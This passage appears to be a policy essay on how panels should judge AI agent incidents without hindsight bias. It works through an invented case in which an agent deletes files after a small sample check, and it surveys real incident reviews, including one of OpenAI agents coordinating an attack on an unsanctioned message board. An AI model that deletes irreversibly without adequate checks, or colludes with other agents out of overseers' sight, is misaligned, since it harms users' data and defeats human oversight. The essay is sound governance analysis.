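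The evaluators at first judged the session in which the agent compared 60 pairs much like the incident, but one of them withdrew a finding of breach after learning that nothing was lost. This is weak evidence against the explanation that a second reading simply makes people stricter, which would probably have raised the number finding a breach here too. A regulator would need results from many panels to properly measure the effect of learning the outcome.

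The shift also can't show how much of the change was a mistake. The three evaluators give different reasons:

- One went back to the log after learning which drawings were lost, and noticed that a file listing at 14:20 gave them different modification dates from their supposed duplicates.
- One wrote that a small business had lost work worth £60,000.
- One wrote that 50 pairs were clearly too few.

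The dates are a good reason to change an answer, because the agent could have seen them before it deleted anything, but the £60,000 is a bad one, because the agent's choice would have been the same if the drawings had been worthless. The comment about 50 pairs is hard to classify, because the evaluator had known the sample size all along but may have thought harder about it the second time. Written reasons can't settle this, since the medical supervisors who marked unlucky trainees down wrote almost entirely about the trainees' reasoning.

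The gunshot study has the same difficulty. The circumstances of a death can be proper evidence of whether it was suicide, so some of those who changed their answers may have been right to.

The shift also doesn't show that the first answers were correct. Evaluators who don't know about a loss may underestimate the risk or miss something like the dates. I would still give the first answers more weight in judging the agent's conduct, and count the second answers only where they point to something in the log. Here that leaves four findings of breach, plus a fifth if the official accepts the point about the dates.

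### From the panel's report to the decision

The panel reports how much its members disagreed as well as how they voted. The nine evaluators' first answers on the incident agreed in only 16 of the 36 possible pairs, the lowest number possible with nine people. After they learned the outcome, 22 pairs agreed. Across all six sessions, kappa rose from 0.50 to 0.60. A reader who saw only the later figures would think the panel more reliable, but learning that the drawings were lost may have swayed its members in the same direction.

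The evaluators also said how many of the 3,100 pairs the agent had to compare. Their first answers were 20, 30, 50, 50, 50, 300, 500, 3,100 and 3,100. The average is 800, which none of them proposed, so the panel lists all nine answers.

The developer, the storage company and the architects then have ten working days to reply. The developer argues that three evaluators reacted to the loss. The architects present a calculation that no evaluator had made. The agent compared 50 pairs in 20 seconds, so it could have compared all 3,100 in about 21 minutes, well before the end of the day.

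The official finds a breach. Five of the nine evaluators had first said there was none, so the official gives reasons for departing from their advice: the deletion was permanent, a full comparison would have taken 21 minutes, and the file listing showed different dates. All of this was in the log by 14:31.

The official leaves out the 52% chance that a random sample of 50 would miss all 40 altered files among the 3,100, because nobody knew the number 40 until after the deletion. The agent could have worked out from 50 matches out of 50 that up to about 6% of the pairs, or roughly 180 files, could still differ. That figure supports the finding without relying on the outcome.

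The official also knows about the drawings, which may have made the architects' argument more convincing to them. One check would be to give the log, the dates and the 21-minute figure to three new evaluators who don't know what happened.

Recommendations about what to do next need the same care. In Lea and colleagues' study, 6 of the 41 safety experts chose a punitive recommendation when the patient suffered little or no harm, and 10 did when the patient died. The official should therefore ask the evaluators to include recommendations in their first answers. The decision to withdraw the model is separate and depends more on reruns than on this one session.

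Finally, the official publishes a more exact standard that requires an agent, if it has time, to compare every pair before permanently deleting files that may be someone's only copy. The notice gives the number of files, the speed of the comparison and the deadline so that later panels can tell whether their case is similar. The standard applies only to sessions after its publication.

### Costs and cases where it fails

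The procedure would take about 30 working days. The five people who set the standard might spend a total of 10 hours on it, the evaluators 27, the case manager 20 and the official 15. At the £188 an hour that English assessors charge for reading, those 72 hours would cost about £13,500, not counting the parties' own costs. That cost is reasonable for a £60,000 loss or a fault that could affect thousands of users, but not for most complaints.

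Sometimes the act itself reveals the harm, as when an agent wipes a company's only database. The case manager can still hide whether a backup restored the data, and the anaesthetists' ratings suggest that hiding the severity of harm is worthwhile. If the press has covered the incident, the case manager can look for evaluators who haven't heard of it, or use a rerun in which the model did the same thing with different files. If neither works, the official should treat every answer as given with knowledge of the outcome.

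Practical experience with sequential unmasking is limited even in forensic science. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it remains unclear how investigators could apply the method at a crime scene. It is easier to withhold parts of a log than parts of a crime scene, but the review's advice to record what investigators learn beforehand also applies to evaluators.

Evaluators may also guess the purpose. Before revealing the outcomes, the case manager can ask each of them which of the six sessions ended badly. If they guessed at random, one or two of the nine would pick the right session. In the invented case, three do, which is not far from chance. If eight did, the first answers would hardly count as blind, though some evaluators might have picked the session because the agent's conduct looked risky rather than because they had spotted a clue.

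### A two-day version for urgent cases

If an agent is still deleting files, its operator should stop it at once, without waiting for a panel. The short version helps with the next decision, which is whether to let the agent resume work:

1. On the first morning, the official writes one question about the facts and one about the conduct, and the case manager cuts the log.
2. That afternoon, three evaluators read the incident and two other sessions, apply the existing behaviour document and answer alone.
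3. They learn the outcome and answer again, and the case manager keeps both sets of answers.
4. On the second morning, the developer and the harmed party have four hours to correct factual errors.
5. The official gives a provisional decision with short reasons. It lapses after 30 working days, by which time the full procedure should have finished.

This version leaves out the separate group that sets the standard, and three evaluators' views are weak evidence of what others would think. Suppose four in nine competent evaluators would find a breach. Three chosen at random would still be unanimous, one way or the other, about 26% of the time. The official should therefore use the short version only to restrict or restore the agent's permissions, not to assign blame, and should choose different evaluators for the full panel.

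### Reviews that already use some of these steps

Several organisations now review AI incidents, but none seems to ask evaluators for a judgment before they know the outcome. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as a young field that concentrates on causes and general patterns. Finding out why an agent deleted files is a different task from deciding whether the agent should have deleted them.

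The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 led to two outside reviews. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. The review gave the public an account from outside the company, but the investigators knew from the start how the episode had ended.

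The 40-member UN panel that Tucker and colleagues criticised wrote the other review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that its brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. That is close to the first step, because it keeps fears about future agents from being mistaken for findings about the incident. Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's choice of incident and its lack of openness. Publishing each member's separate first answer would address part of that complaint.

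In September 2026, OpenAI published its process for disclosing its own incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who argue for disclosure and are overruled can take the case to senior leaders. These deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days a full panel would need, but the teams decide only what to disclose, not whether the conduct was acceptable.

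Algorithm Audit, a European organisation, comes closest to the last step. Its staff told the European AI Fund that its independent commissions publish advice on particular algorithms as a starting point for public debate. They call this advice "algoprudence". Developers and people affected by the algorithms sit on the commissions, so they help shape the advice. The sixth step instead lets them challenge it through a right of reply, which is fairer in a dispute over one loss because neither side votes on its own case.

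An outside panel would also need access to the record. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents, specifying which data developers must preserve, and extending mandatory reporting to near misses. Reports of near misses would also give panels a supply of sessions that ended well.
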